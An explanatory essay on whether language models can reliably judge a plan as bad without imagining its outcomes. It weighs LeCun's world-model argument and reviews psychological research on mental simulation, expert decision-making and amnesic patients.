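# Can a system that cannot imagine outcomes judge that an idea is bad?

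## The argument and the notions it rests on

Carrying hot soup home in a paper shopping bag is a bad plan, and most people reject it as soon as they hear it, without having to try it. People make such judgments all day about shortcuts, purchases, experiments and what to say to a colleague, usually before anything has gone wrong. A plan, or idea, is a described course of action meant to reach a goal. It is bad if it would fail or if its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

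Psychologists have long asked how people judge that an idea is bad. The question now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them whether a business idea is sound or an experiment is worth running. On a familiar account of human judgement, a person judges a plan to carry soup in a paper bag by imagining the paper darkening and the bottom giving way. A language model that learned from text has never watched a bag give way, and some researchers hold that it cannot imagine this happening. If imagining is the only dependable method, the model's opinion of the soup plan is worth little, however fluent it sounds.

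### The argument in four steps

Premise by premise, the reasoning runs:

1. People judge plans by imagining their outcomes.
2. Nothing else gives reliable judgement.
3. Language models cannot imagine outcomes.
4. So language models cannot reliably judge that an idea is bad.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is meant to support premise 2. People are the best judges of plans we know, and they judge by imagining, so judging plans probably requires imagining. That inference is weak by itself, because another system might do the same job differently. A person finds a word in a dictionary by alphabetical order, for example, while a computer can calculate the word's storage address from its letters without searching. Premise 1 also matters because if people sometimes judge well without imagining anything, then something other than imagining gives reliable judgement,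 and premise 2 is false.

Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. Experiments on human planning and studies of experts who decide at a glance are relevant to premise 1. Researchers can test premise 2 by studying people who cannot form mental scenes and game-playing programs that pick strong moves without looking ahead. Evidence on premise 3 comes from attempts to find out what language models compute internally and from their answers about what physical objects can do. Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by giving models plans with a hidden flaw, or research ideas whose results the models have not seen, and counting the errors. A good score would show that premise 2 or premise 3 is false, but not which one.

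### What a language model is

A language model is a program that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild describes its core as a very large network that receives a string of words, such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", and has to predict the missing one. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which large models have billions, to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that another program can check, so that it follows instructions and reasons in writing. Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer, in which it may list steps, try an approach, flag an error and start over.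 This text becomes input for later predictions, so the model can build on its earlier results.

### LeCun's version

The best-known proponent of the argument is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He presented it in a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes a definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. Such predictions make planning possible. LeCun said that almost none of today's "agentic" systems, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, can predict the results of their actions. He called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one.

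LeCun (2026) contrasts two designs in *World Models*, the slides for the lecture. The first maps a state to an action. It has learned what to do in similar situations but cannot predict what the action will cause. LeCun puts agents built on language models in this class. The second design proposes a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the outcome, compares that outcome with the task, and keeps searching until it finds a sequence that accomplishes the task. Given the soup and the bag, a state-to-action robot pours if its training examples suggest pouring. A planning robot predicts that pouring would tear the bag, so it looks for a saucepan with a lid instead.

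In the same slides, LeCun states premise 1, that humans and animals plan complex sequences of actions by predicting the consequences. He states premise 2 most plainly in an interview. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* (2026) quotes him calling prediction of consequences "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable" and, for premise 3, saying that language models are "completely incapable" of it. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols.

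LeCun comes closest to discussing how plans are judged in another interview, which the Taiwanese financial news site Anue (鉅亨網) reported in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. He says that before crossing a road, people run a small simulation to check whether a car is coming and whether it would be safer to wait a few seconds. A language model can write a sentence about what might happen if it crossed, but on his account it is repeating a pattern from its training text. When it reasons in writing, he says, it compares which passage sounds more like a good plan, and the comparison leaves out the state of the world after the plan. He cites models that advise walking to a car wash 100 metres away, which would leave the car behind. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he still held this view on 12 October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that text prediction does well where sequences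 are predictable, as in programming, and that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language.

He supports premise 3 partly by comparing how much data a language model and a child take in. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) at three bytes each, or roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and each of the child's two million optic nerve fibres carries about a byte per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has therefore taken in slightly more data than the model, all of it directly from the world. The arithmetic is right, but premise 3 depends on how much a text written by people who watched bags tear can convey about tearing bags, and comparing amounts of data does not settle that.

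There are other reasons to be careful about citing LeCun in support of the four steps. He is criticising systems that act, mostly in the physical world, and judging somebody else's plan is a different task. A robot might choose its own actions badly and still recognise a bad plan described to it. His wording also varies in strength, from "almost none" at Brown to "completely incapable" in the interview with Gamble. In that interview he also describes written reasoning as a very inefficient way of getting text predictors to "approach reasoning", which fits poorly with complete incapacity. He also has a stake in the answer, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build the world models he recommends.

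### Newport, Sutton and the other side

Two years before the Brown lecture, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in a New Yorker essay, *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* In his own summary of the essay, he argued that people constantly simulate the future, such as when they guess how a reply will shift the mood of a conversation or how fast each checkout line will move. He argued that language models will never do this because their networks pass information forward through fixed layers and cannot go back or explore.

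His evidence was a set of failures by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Researchers gave it the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 failed to find the answer, which is to change the 4 to a 6. They also asked for a poem that made sense and ended with its first line in reverse. GPT-4 reversed the line, but it had chosen a first line that made no sense backwards: "Crowd the across voice his heard I." In Newport's view, both tasks require looking ahead to what a change will do.

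Models have since overcome these particular failures, and LeCun himself assumes in his slides that AI wins medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim about architecture remains, but a reader promptly answered it under Newport's post. The program does produce each word in a one-way pass, but that word then goes back in as input, which creates a loop, and a user can tell the program to plan step by step and follow the plan. Models now use this loop heavily when they reason in writing.

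Newport and LeCun also disagree about what counts as simulating, though neither remarks on it. Newport includes arithmetic, so a model that can work out the effect of swapping a 4 for a 6 is already simulating, which casts doubt on premise 3. LeCun excludes arithmetic, so premise 3 can still hold however well models do in mathematics competitions, but the argument then applies only to plans whose consequences lie outside the symbols being manipulated.

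Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards for its actions), has a stricter standard than either. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a program must build a model of the world to imitate so much text. Sutton disagreed, saying that such a program can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. Patel pointed out that one can ask the program what a user is likely to reply. Sutton granted that it would answer well, but he would not call the answer a prediction in any substantive sense, because the program is not surprised if things turn out otherwise and does not change as a result.

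That is a good reason to doubt that a deployed model learns from its mistakes, but a weaker reason to doubt its verdict on the soup. A person who foresees that the bag will tear has judged the plan correctly, whether or not she would have learned anything if the bag had held. LeCun's definition requires predicting the next state, given a state and an action, and a program that never learns anything new could do that.

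Others accept parts of the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models extract correlations between bits of language and lack world models, which is premise 3. An essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM calls the models amazing generators of ideas but says nothing in their training suggests principled reasoning. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, reaches a narrower form of the conclusion. It separates business strategy tasks for which a detector of text patterns is reliable from those for which human thinking remains indispensable.

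Opponents of the argument usually deny premise 3. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, saying in 2023 that to predict the next word well enough is to understand the reality that produced it. For example, a program can better continue a story in which someone pours soup into a paper bag if it has some grasp of what wet paper does. The writer James Somers makes a related argument in an essay that Newport discusses with some sympathy in *When it Comes to AI*. Somers argues that thinking is using a compressed model of the world to predict what comes next, and that language models work in a similar way. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended the continued scaling-up of language models against LeCun in a public debate that The Decoder reported. Sutskever's point shows why training would favour a world model, but finding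 out whether training produces one, and how good it is, requires examining trained models.

### What counts as imagining an outcome

"Imagine" is too vague a word for the three premises that rely on it. The exact notion is mental simulation, which means using a model of how things change to predict, step by step, the states an action would lead to. A world model is whatever part of a system predicts the next state from the present state and an action. In the soup example, the first state is a dry bag and a full pot. Pouring the soup leads to a wet bag with soup in it, and lifting the bag then leads to a split bag and a puddle. Each state depends on the previous state and the action taken. If the soup were replaced with dry lentils, the prediction should change from the second state onwards.

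A system doesn't need to picture an outcome to predict it, a point LeCun emphasizes. He told Gamble that if you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, so a system that tries to foresee every detail is attempting the impossible. He thinks a world model should predict in an abstract form that leaves out the unpredictable details, and in his slides he rules out video generators and full-scale simulators.

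Visual imagery is therefore different from predicting outcomes. One person can vividly picture a steaming brown bag without predicting anything from it, and another can foresee that the bag will split without picturing anything. Embodied simulation is mental simulation that reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and moving, so a person half-feels the heat through the paper and the weight starting to sag. A program without a body cannot do that. Premise 3 follows from this only if all mental simulation is embodied, which is a further, controversial claim.

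Verbal inference works from general statements. For example, wet paper tears and soup will wet the bag, so the bag will tear. Such inference can gradually become simulation. Sentences that follow the bag from one state to the next, and would come out differently for lentils, meet the definition of simulation even though they are in words, but sentences that only attach a stock warning to the word "paper" do not. A language model's written reasoning could be either, and reading it does not always reveal which. LeCun's claim that this reasoning is all stock phrases concerns how the text is produced, so it needs evidence from varied cases or from inside the model.

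In direct evaluation, the judge scores a plan from its description, using what it learned from past cases, without working through the intermediate states. For example, it might reject a plan to carry hot liquid home in a paper bag because the combination resembles things that ended badly. Someone who judges this way may not know what exactly would go wrong, or may make up an explanation afterwards, such as the bag splitting.

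The argument works only if "imagining" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means picturing, premise 3 is easy to grant for a program trained only on text, but premise 2 is hard to believe, since LeCun himself thinks the pictures are unnecessary. If it means mental simulation, premise 2 is a serious hypothesis, but premise 3 is no longer obvious. A world model can be abstract, so a language model's lack of vision isn't enough to rule one out.

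### Predicting an outcome and calling it bad

Even a perfect simulation only describes an outcome, such as a paper bag splitting and spilling soup on the pavement. That description doesn't include a judgment that the outcome is bad, and a teacher showing a class what water does to paper would be pleased with it. To reject the plan, a system also needs an evaluator, the part that rates how good or bad a plan or a predicted outcome is.

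Engineers build the two parts separately. In LeCun's design, write *s*₀ for the state at the start, *a*₀ and *a*₁ for two successive actions, and *f* for the world model. Then

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *a*₀) and *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *a*₁),

and the world model's work ends there. A task cost then measures how far the final state is from the goal, while guardrail costs penalise unsafe states. His slides use a trip from his New York office to Paris, where the quantity to bring down is the distance to Paris. As 鉅亨網 reports, he concedes that such a system can fail in two ways: the predictions may be inaccurate, or someone may have designed the costs badly. In the second case it would foresee the puddle exactly and approve the plan.

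Sutton divides his ideal agent in much the same way. A transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, and the agent learns this model by observing what happens. A value function produces a number for how well things are going. In the chess example Sutton gave Patel, the number rises as soon as a player captures a piece, because the value function has learned to forecast the long-run result from the position alone, without playing out the moves in between. This is direct evaluation, and it is central to Sutton's theory even though he insists on prediction.

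So premise 2 cannot be quite right as it stands. A predicted outcome needs a score. The evaluator could get one by simulating further (the puddle leads to a missed dinner, the missed dinner to a bad evening), but at some point it has to score a state without looking beyond it. Every judgement by simulation therefore includes some direct evaluation, and if direct evaluation were never reliable, simulation would not be either.

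A defender can retreat to a narrower version of premise 2, that learned scores are trustworthy for outcomes but not for plans. This has some merit. Spilled food is the same loss however it happens, and it can happen in endless ways, so a system that has learned a modest number of bad outcomes can judge a great many plans, provided it can work out where each one ends. But some outcomes are as hard to score as any plan, such as a better job in a city where one knows nobody, and some plans, like the soup plan, are recognizably bad from their description. One therefore has to measure, task by task, where learned scores can be trusted.

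The split also allows a second argument for the conclusion that does not need premise 3. Newport writes in *When it Comes to AI* that a deployed language model cannot have "any notion of an outcome being desirable or not". Sutton likewise holds that nothing is better or worse without a goal, and that text prediction does not provide one. If they are right, a model could foresee the puddle and still have no basis for objecting to it.

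Patel replied that developers do give models goals, such as getting mathematics problems right, and that models can be seen writing that their approach is mistaken and starting again. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he thinks is close to ordinary planning, but not for the physical world, whose consequences a system has to learn. The narrow point at issue was the evaluator, not the predictor, and on that point Patel's reply seems to me stronger than Sutton allowed, because rewards in training make some outputs count as better than others, whatever the subject. Whether a scoring habit acquired this way is an evaluator in the full sense or a copy of other people's verdicts is a separate dispute. One position in it is the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's account of valence, the brain's own signal of good and bad.

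### What "reliable" means

A judge of plans can make a miss, which is accepting a bad plan, or a false alarm, which is rejecting a good one. Suppose ten plans out of a hundred are bad. A judge that approves all of them is right ninety times but useless, since it misses every bad plan, while one that rejects them all has no misses and ninety false alarms. The percentage of correct answers can hide either fault, so describing a judge requires both the share of bad plans it accepts and the share of good plans it rejects.

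Reliable judgement means few misses and few false alarms, on unfamiliar plans as well as familiar ones. Learned patterns are most likely to fail on the unfamiliar ones. A judge that has learned only that liquids and paper go badly together will be right about the soup, but it will wrongly reject a plan to boil water in a paper cup over a flame. That plan works because the water keeps the paper too cool to burn. A judge that simulates outcomes could make the same mistake if its world model leaves out how water carries heat away.

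The argument does not specify how many errors count as few. The limit cannot be zero, because people who imagine outcomes carefully still approve bad plans, and premise 2 would then rule out the method it is meant to support. The fair standard is how well competent people judge the same plans from the same description, without trying them out.

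## Evidence that people judge plans by imagining them

The idea that people judge a plan by trying it out in their heads is much older than language models. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and influential statement of it in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out several actions, choose the best and react to a situation before it arises. For example, an engineer can design a bridge in his mind and know that it will bear a train, without building one bridge after another and sending a train over each.

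Craik divided the process into three steps. The thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and then translates the result back into a prediction about the world. The symbols form a model if they work like the thing they stand for in the respects that matter at the time, but they don't have to look like it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations of different frequencies, and its output rose and fell as the tide did.

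A model of Craik's kind could therefore consist of words. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to later psychological work on the subject, adds that he thought human reasoning was based on verbal rules. So Craik supports premise 1 but not premise 3. He also presented his idea as a hypothesis and allowed that minds may also work in other ways. He argued for it because modelling works in engineering and the nervous system seemed capable of it, but he called the physiological evidence scanty.

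### Ease of imagining as a guide to likelihood

Four decades later, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began testing what people do when they run such a model. In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), they proposed that people often use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, judging how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it coming about. For example, someone wondering whether two of their friends who have never met will get along imagines the first meeting and notices how easily it goes well or badly.

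Kahneman and Tversky studied how people imagine past events turning out differently. In one experiment, students read about Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who shared a limousine to the airport, got stuck in traffic and arrived 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight had left on time, but Mr. Tees's had left late, just five minutes before he arrived. Almost all the students (96%) said Mr. Tees would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights, so disappointed expectations cannot explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

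In another study, students read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at an intersection. One group of 62 read that he had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore. A second group of 61 read that he had left early and taken his regular route. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. In the first group, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the time he left. In the second, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. The students tended to change whatever had been unusual back to normal. Nobody wrote that Mr. Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him too.

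This evidence suggests that people tend to imagine events taking their normal course, and Kahneman and Tversky saw that this could mislead planners. Each step of a plan is likely to go as intended, so people who imagine carrying out the plan usually imagine it succeeding, even though the chance that something goes wrong somewhere may be high. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan works with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If Kahneman and Tversky were right, people who judge plans by imagining them should be especially prone to missing bad ones, the error that psychologists now study as the planning fallacy.

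They offered this as a conjecture and said that research on it was lacking. Their students' answers are better evidence of which alternatives came to mind than of how the students thought of them. The students also weren't judging plans, so evidence about how people decide what to do next has to come from other studies.

### Fireground commanders

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. The commanders had made most of these decisions in less than a minute.

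In 127 cases (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that goes with it. In 18 cases (12%), he deliberately compared options. In the remaining 11 (7%), the situation was unfamiliar and he had to construct an option. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one week-long fire at an oil pumping station, where officers made many decisions in groups.

Klein and his colleagues used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a commander thinks of a first option by recognizing the situation as a familiar type. If the situation fits that type well, he carries out the option. If the fit is doubtful, he examines the option first, often by imagining how his crew would carry it out and what difficulties might arise. He then adopts it, changes it, or drops it and considers the next one. He rarely has two options in mind at once.

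One commander, for example, arrived at a crashed car with the driver trapped inside. The standard procedure was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He spent a few seconds imagining his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how they would support the man's back. He imagined the rescue at least twice, found no problem and ordered his crew to do it, and it worked.

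Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. He first considered the standard harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and judged that attaching it from behind would strain her back. Tests the next day showed that he was right. He rejected a second device for similar reasons and chose a ladder belt, which fastens easily from behind. But ladder belts are sized for sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, fortunately into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had found the problem with the harness by imagining its use, but he had not foreseen that the belt would be too loose. He realised afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would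 have been better.

These cases fit premise 1 well, but they are not typical of the study. In the 127 cases of recognition, the commanders reported no conscious examination of the option. One of them led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not match the pattern he knew from other fires. On either account, he rejected the plan of staying inside without foreseeing what was wrong with it.

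Interviews are limited as evidence about thinking because the officers were recalling events, sometimes from years earlier, and people cannot directly observe how their own minds work. When an officer could not name an alternative he might have chosen, the interviewers sometimes suggested one so that the moment could count as a decision point. They did not formally check whether different coders classified the decisions the same way. They also did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct, so the study provides evidence about when experts imagine outcomes but little about how reliable their imagining is.

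Recordings of people at work don't rely on their memory. Christensen and Schunn (2009), in *The Role and Impact of Mental Simulation in Design*, analysed recordings of engineers designing products and found that the engineers were more uncertain than usual about whatever they began to simulate mentally. Fireground commanders likewise imagined an option when they doubted it. Checking only doubtful options saves time, but it fails when people don't doubt a flawed option, as when the commander at the overpass had no doubts about the size of the belt.

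Klein (1993), in a later chapter for *Decision Making in Action*, wrote that people are more likely to rely on recognition when they are experienced and short of time. They are more likely to analyse options when the information is abstract rather than perceptual, or when they have to justify their choice to others. A written business plan is more abstract than a burning building, so the fireground results may not extend to it.

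### Pulleys, gears and a physics engine in the head

Laboratory studies offer tighter control, though on simpler questions. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of them before criticising the theory that grew out of them. In a 1992 study, Mary Hegarty showed people diagrams of systems with three pulleys, one or two ropes and a weight, asked how the parts would move, and recorded where they looked. She concluded that they followed the chain of causes from one part to the next rather than picturing the whole system running.

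In 1996, Daniel Schwartz and John Black showed people two touching gears of different sizes, one with a knob on its rim and the other with a matching groove, and asked whether the knob would meet the groove when the gears turned. People could answer by imagining the gears turning, or by comparing the lengths of rim from the point of contact to the knob and from the point of contact to the groove. Equal lengths of rim pass the point of contact, so the knob and groove meet only if these two lengths are equal. Schwartz and Black reasoned that imagining should take longer the further the gears have to turn, while comparing lengths should take about the same time whatever the angle. Their data largely supported this. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the movement, and a schematic one resembling a geometry problem encouraged them to compare lengths.

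More recent work describes the imagining as a computation. A video game's physics engine works out how objects fall, roll and collide. It starts from a complete description of the scene, computes the state a fraction of a second later, and repeats this until something of interest happens. This is mental simulation, except that the planner takes no further action as the scene unfolds. One theory is that people have such an engine in their heads. Because people see a scene only roughly, the engine in this theory runs the scene repeatedly, shifting the starting positions a little at random each time. The proportion of runs that end in a given outcome is its estimate of that outcome's probability. If a tower of blocks falls in eight runs out of ten, the estimate is 80%, and the person says the tower will fall. Psychologists call this a "noisy Newton" model because it combines Newtonian physics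 with noise from the person's imperfect knowledge.

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum tested the theory in 2013. They showed people a tower of blocks and asked whether it was stable and, if not, which way it would fall. In other experiments, people saw several towers of red and green blocks on a table, were told where something would hit the table, and predicted whether more red or more green blocks would fall off. Davis and colleagues, critics of the theory, report that people's answers fit a noisy Newton model in which the blocks' positions were uncertain. Battaglia and his colleagues thought the same engine might explain how people see that a grocery bag is badly packed and likely to tear, a judgment similar to the one about the soup plan.

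The noisy Newton model also matched people's behaviour when Kevin Smith and Edward Vul asked them to move a paddle to catch a bouncing ball whose later path was hidden. To match where people put the paddle, however, Smith and Vul had to assume a bias towards the centre of the screen, which the model's physics does not predict.

### Too weak and too strong

Davis and colleagues accept that something like simulation plays a role in physical reasoning, but they think it is a small part of a larger system. One of them is Gary Marcus, whose claim that language models lack world models supports premise 3. Here he argues against a strong form of premise 1. The two positions are compatible because a person can have a rich model of the world and use it in ways other than running it forward like a video game.

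Their first complaint is that the theory is too weak, because people can do things that a physics engine does badly or not at all. In an experiment by Smith and others, people watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and guessed continuously whether it would reach a green target or a red one first. Most of the guesses fitted a noisy Newton model. But in some layouts the ball could reach one target only by passing through the other, and people saw this much earlier than the model predicted. They could see it from the layout, without following the ball through its bounces as a simulator has to.

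Davis and colleagues also think the theory is too strong, because it implies that people are more accurate than they often are. When researchers asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string in mid-swing, many of the drawings were not even roughly the right shape. People did much better when asked to place a bucket to catch the weight, although the physical event is the same. If they used one accurate engine for both tasks, they should have been able to draw the path that led to the bucket. Davis and colleagues infer that people use different methods for different tasks.

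They add that researchers have mostly studied situations that physics engines handle well. Familiar events can be very hard to simulate, even for experts. An ordinary household has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and most people know what would happen if they used the wrong one, but a programmer would struggle to write a simulator that covers them all. Wet paper tearing under the weight of hot soup is also hard to simulate, yet a child can predict it without anything like a correct theory of how wet fibres separate.

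Defenders of simulation can reply that people run partial or simplified simulations. Hegarty's account of the pulleys already describes such simulations, and she later argued that people combine simulation with rules and with breaking a problem into parts. Battaglia and his colleagues said that the mental engine gives up precision for speed, although Davis and colleagues point out that the engine in Battaglia's computer model does not. Smith and his colleagues conceded that people may sometimes reason about a layout without simulating it.

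The reply deals fairly well with the complaint that full simulation demands too much. It explains the pendulum results less well, because a simplified engine should make the same error whether a person draws the weight's path or places a bucket to catch it. Catching the weight may use a practical skill that drawing does not, but then the two tasks use different methods, as the critics said. Also, if a "simulation" may skip most of the intermediate states and use rules for the rest, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that people simulate. The bouncing ball result alone counts against the view that imagining is necessary, because people got the right answer sooner than simulation could have produced it.

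All of this concerns simulation in Davis and colleagues' narrow sense, a process resembling a physics engine. Their examples don't rule out that people predict outcomes in coarser steps, such as thinking that the bag will get wet and then that it will split.

### How far ahead people look

Most plans have more than one step, with several options at each. *K* options at each of *N* steps give *K*ᴺ possible sequences, so five options over eight steps give 390,625. Nobody imagines them all. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews what psychologists now believe about how people plan despite this.

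People judge plans partly by imagining outcomes and partly by remembering past results. In a widely used experiment, a person makes one of two first choices, each of which usually leads to its own set of options and occasionally to the other set, and then makes a second choice that may pay money. Suppose a first choice leads to the less usual set, and that set pays. Someone who just repeats what has paid will make the same first choice again, while someone who uses a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice usually leads to the options that paid. People's behaviour is a mixture of the two. This result has since become harder to interpret, because some researchers have shown that a clever enough learner without a model could behave like a planner, and others that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could look like someone repeating what paid.

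People also cut the search short. They drop branches that look unpromising, which saves effort but can discard a good plan that begins with a loss. When they have to hurry, they look fewer steps ahead rather than examine each step less precisely. On one account, a person looks a few steps ahead and then uses habit to score the resulting position, based on what similar positions have led to before. The game-playing programs in a later section combine simulation and direct evaluation in the same way.

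The review's best-developed example is a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. A computer model predicts people's moves using an evaluator, which scores each position by adding up weighted features such as three pieces in a row, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. The model then looks ahead from the moves that score best and drops those that score badly. When researchers fitted it to players of different strength, they found that experts search deeper than novices and also evaluate positions better, because they overlook fewer features.

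Psychologists still disagree about whether looking ahead or recognising patterns matters more in chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in how stronger and weaker players looked ahead, but the stronger ones were better at remembering positions from games. Some later researchers concluded that experts are mainly better at recognising patterns. Others made players move quickly or count backwards during games, which should interfere with looking ahead but not with recognition, and found that this affected experts more than novices. An analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players spent more time on positions where looking ahead was more useful, and that this was truer of stronger players.

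How many steps people look ahead therefore depends on their skill, the time they have and whether they expect more thought to change their decision. Researchers can't observe this search directly, so they mostly infer it by fitting a model to people's choices. A good fit shows that people choose as if they were searching in that way. Recordings of brain activity provide some independent support. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, place cells in its hippocampus fire in sequence along the possible paths ahead, and similar sequences in people are related to what they decide.

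### From often to always

The studies above are strong evidence that people sometimes judge plans by imagining them, but few were designed to test whether people have to. A 1999 experiment by Schwartz, also described by Davis and colleagues, comes close. Schwartz asked people about two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, filled with water to the same height. They had to say which glass must be tilted further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

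For most people, then, imagining really does help with this problem. But there is another way to solve it. As a glass tilts, the water rises on one side by half the glass's width times the tangent of the angle. If the glasses have height *H* and width *w* and the water stands at height *h*, at least halfway up, the water reaches the rim when

tan *θ* = 2(*H* − *h*)/*w*.

A smaller *w* gives a larger angle, so the narrow glass has to tilt further. Someone who knows this can answer correctly without imagining either glass, just as some people looking at gears compared lengths instead of imagining the gears turning. Schwartz's 19 wrong answers came from people who neither imagined the glasses nor knew the formula. They show that guessing is a poor substitute for imagining, but premise 2 is true only if every substitute is poor.

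## How people judge plans without imagining them

If imagining outcomes is the only reliable way to judge a plan, people who cannot imagine them should judge plans badly. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, are nearly unable to imagine outcomes. People need the hippocampus to remember their own experiences, and damage to it can also leave them unable to picture events that have not happened.

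Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, asked five amnesic patients and ten healthy people to imagine ten scenes, including a beach, a pub and something they might do the next weekend. They scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60, and the patients averaged 27.54 while the healthy people averaged 45.06. The patients could name things that belong on a beach, but they tended to describe their scenes as separate images rather than one place. On a measure of how well the scene held together in space, they averaged 0.10 and the healthy people 3.68.

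One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as people without amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) report in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* that he had lost half the volume of each hippocampus but that the remaining tissue was still active. A diagnosis of amnesia therefore doesn't prove that a patient cannot imagine, so researchers have to test each patient's ability to do so.

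### Choosing for a future one cannot picture

A motorcycle accident left a patient known as K.C. with no memory of the events of his life. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) recounts an interview in which the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. He described his mind as blank and compared the task to looking for a chair in an empty room.

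One might expect someone who cannot picture tomorrow to care little about it. Psychologists can check this by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Most people value a delayed reward less the longer they have to wait, and a common formula for its present value is

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts the future. Someone who is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a month has a *k* of 0.25 per month, so $100 in a year is worth $25 to them today. Someone who disregarded the future would have a much larger *k* and would accept almost any sum now.

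K.C. discounted future rewards about as much as healthy people do, according to *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011). In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* (2015), the same group compared six amnesic patients with 20 healthy people and found no detectable difference in their choices. They then asked everyone to imagine an event in their own lives, such as a grandchild's birthday, around the time the larger, later sum would arrive. This cue makes healthy people more willing to wait, and it had the same effect on most of the patients, although they could not describe such events in any detail. Other researchers did not find this effect in their own patients.

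The patients also weighed risks normally, and even shared a well-known inconsistency. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret gambling away a sure gain. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues found the same pattern in people who cannot imagine their own futures, and concluded that imagined regret does not explain it.

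Amnesic patients are therefore less confined to the present than neurologists once thought. But these choices differ from judging a plan, because someone offered $100 in a month already knows the outcome and only has to decide what it is worth. The patients' normal choices show that they can value an outcome without imagining it, but not that they could have worked out the outcome themselves. There is also no correct rate of discounting, so these results show only that the patients choose like other people, not that they choose well.

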